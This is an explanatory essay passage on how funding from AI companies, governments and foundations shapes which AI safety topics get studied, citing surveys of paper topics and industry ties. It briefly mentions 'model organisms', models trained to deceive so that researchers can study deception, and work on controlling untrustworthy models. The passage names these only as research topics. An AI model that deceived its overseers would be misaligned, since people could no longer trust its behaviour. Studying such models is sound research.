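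The medical evidence applies most directly when an AI company pays someone to test its model. The company could choose an easy test, compare its model with a weak rival or keep a bad result private, and the published evaluation would still be technically sound. The evidence is much less relevant to alignment theory, which has no product to favour. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that even within medicine, researchers know less about how industry money affects basic science than about how it affects trials. The ratios also cover only the results of studies, while much of the worry about AI safety funding is that it influences which questions researchers choose to study.

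### Company money in universities

For AI, the best-known study is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which measured how many academics had taken company money. It searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for awards or grants from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Of the 149 professors whose funding was known, 77 (52%) had received company money. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had. Including past jobs at companies and company support during graduate study raised that number to 32 of 33.

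These percentages could be too high or too low for the whole group, because 118 professors published too little about their funding to classify. All four universities are also unusually rich and close to industry. More importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded professors wrote different papers from unfunded ones. They did not accuse anyone of dishonesty, but argued that professors who need grants will adapt their proposals to what companies like. That is plausible, but their data show only how many professors might have felt that pressure.

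*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring an effect. It examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, collaboration or employment. Readers could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20% of cases.

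They then grouped the articles by subject. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. This pattern fits the worry that company money shifts researchers' attention from products to customers, but does not prove it. Scientists who study users may need company data more.

A company can skew what a field studies without influencing any individual researcher. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Suppose five researchers study platform design and five study user behaviour, and a company funds only those who study users. All ten keep saying what they believe, but the funded five can hire students, publish more and win promotion, so after some years most of the field studies users.

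This kind of selection could easily happen in AI safety, where companies also control much of the data and a few programmes support many careers. But any funder could cause it. A foundation that paid only for work on catastrophic risk would change the field in the same way.

### What AI companies' safety teams publish

Delaney and colleagues sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways of training models on human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. None was about controlling untrustworthy models, and none was mainly about the safety of AI systems interacting with each other.

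They also asked what companies stood to gain from each subject in reputation, compliance with regulation and more useful products. Training on human feedback helps with all three, since it makes a chatbot more helpful and less offensive. Companies gain little from "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception. These add nothing to a product, may alarm the public and could encourage regulation.

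Delaney and colleagues concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design" might progress slowly without outside money. Safety by design looks for AI systems that researchers can prove are safe. Funding decisions partly support this conclusion. The British research agency ARIA had already put £59 million into provably safe AI. But Google DeepMind joined a $10 million call on multi-agent safety in 2026, after customers had begun to use AI agents, so a company's interests can change quickly. The paper count also missed unpublished work, and its search rules excluded some of DeepMind's papers on interacting agents.

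A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compared 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. It searched titles and abstracts for keywords related to the risks of AI products already in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and errors in medicine or finance. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered these subjects.

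They attribute the gap to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that puts speculative catastrophes ahead of present harms. But the universities' figure was only 6%. If company incentives were the main cause, we would expect a bigger difference, unless company money has shaped the universities' work too. Another likely reason is lack of access to records of how people use AI products, which the companies keep.

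### How much depends on the definition of safety

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share about ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

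Part of that contrast follows from how Silva classified the papers. Silva assigned each paper to one category, putting research on discrimination under ethics and research on misuse, misalignment and catastrophe under safety, so few papers about racial harm could have counted as safety. Silva replies that this definition comes from the field's dominant institutions, and that drawing the line there is a choice about whose harm matters.

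*Brainrot* (2026) used a different method, a keyword search, and found that safety made up about 12% of papers at leading conferences in 2025, nearly twice Silva's share. Discrimination and hate speech were among the main topics. It argues that researchers still overlook addiction to AI and the loss of skills among people who rely on it.

Neither study traced who paid for the papers, so neither can show that funders caused the gaps. They do show where money is likely to be scarce, since AI safety funders' programmes offer little funding to researchers who study racial bias.

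### The case for company and government money

The older funders also shared an outlook. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), effective altruism has heavily influenced AI safety research by treating the prevention of human extinction as a moral priority. In its 2025 appeal for more donors, Coefficient Giving acknowledged gaps in its support for technical research and conservative policy groups. The field has always been broader than its main donors' interests, though. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) surveyed peer-reviewed safety research and found work on many kinds of risk, at every stage from design to use.

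Newer funders already pay for a wider range of work. The UK institute funded research on how hospitals and energy grids would cope with AI failures. The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund studies of how AI affects children, which would begin to fill one of the gaps that *Brainrot* describes. Companies can also take a broader view of safety than their critics expect. Silva notes that Nvidia's safety framework covers large-scale unlawful discrimination and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes, although most leading developers' frameworks cover neither.

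Companies also have models, data and computing power that no foundation can buy. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Citations measure attention, not quality, but other researchers evidently find the work useful. Commercial interest can also spread a safety method. Researchers first developed training on human feedback to make AI safer, and companies adopted it widely because it improved their products.

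Even Abdalla and Abdalla, who criticize company funding, wrote that critical research was nearly impossible unless companies granted access to their systems. They wanted laws forcing companies to open those systems to independent academics, which would separate access from funding.

Outside judgement may be harder to get than money or computing, because new funders often consult people the older ones already trust. Schmidt Sciences' advisory board for AI safety includes JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Coefficient Giving for years. Their experience helps Schmidt Sciences find good projects, but they are less likely than outsiders to question what the field considers important.

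Foundations from outside the field could do that. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation paid for Strauss and colleagues' study of neglected risks. None of them is among the 13 funders whose AI safety budgets the Bulletin adds up.
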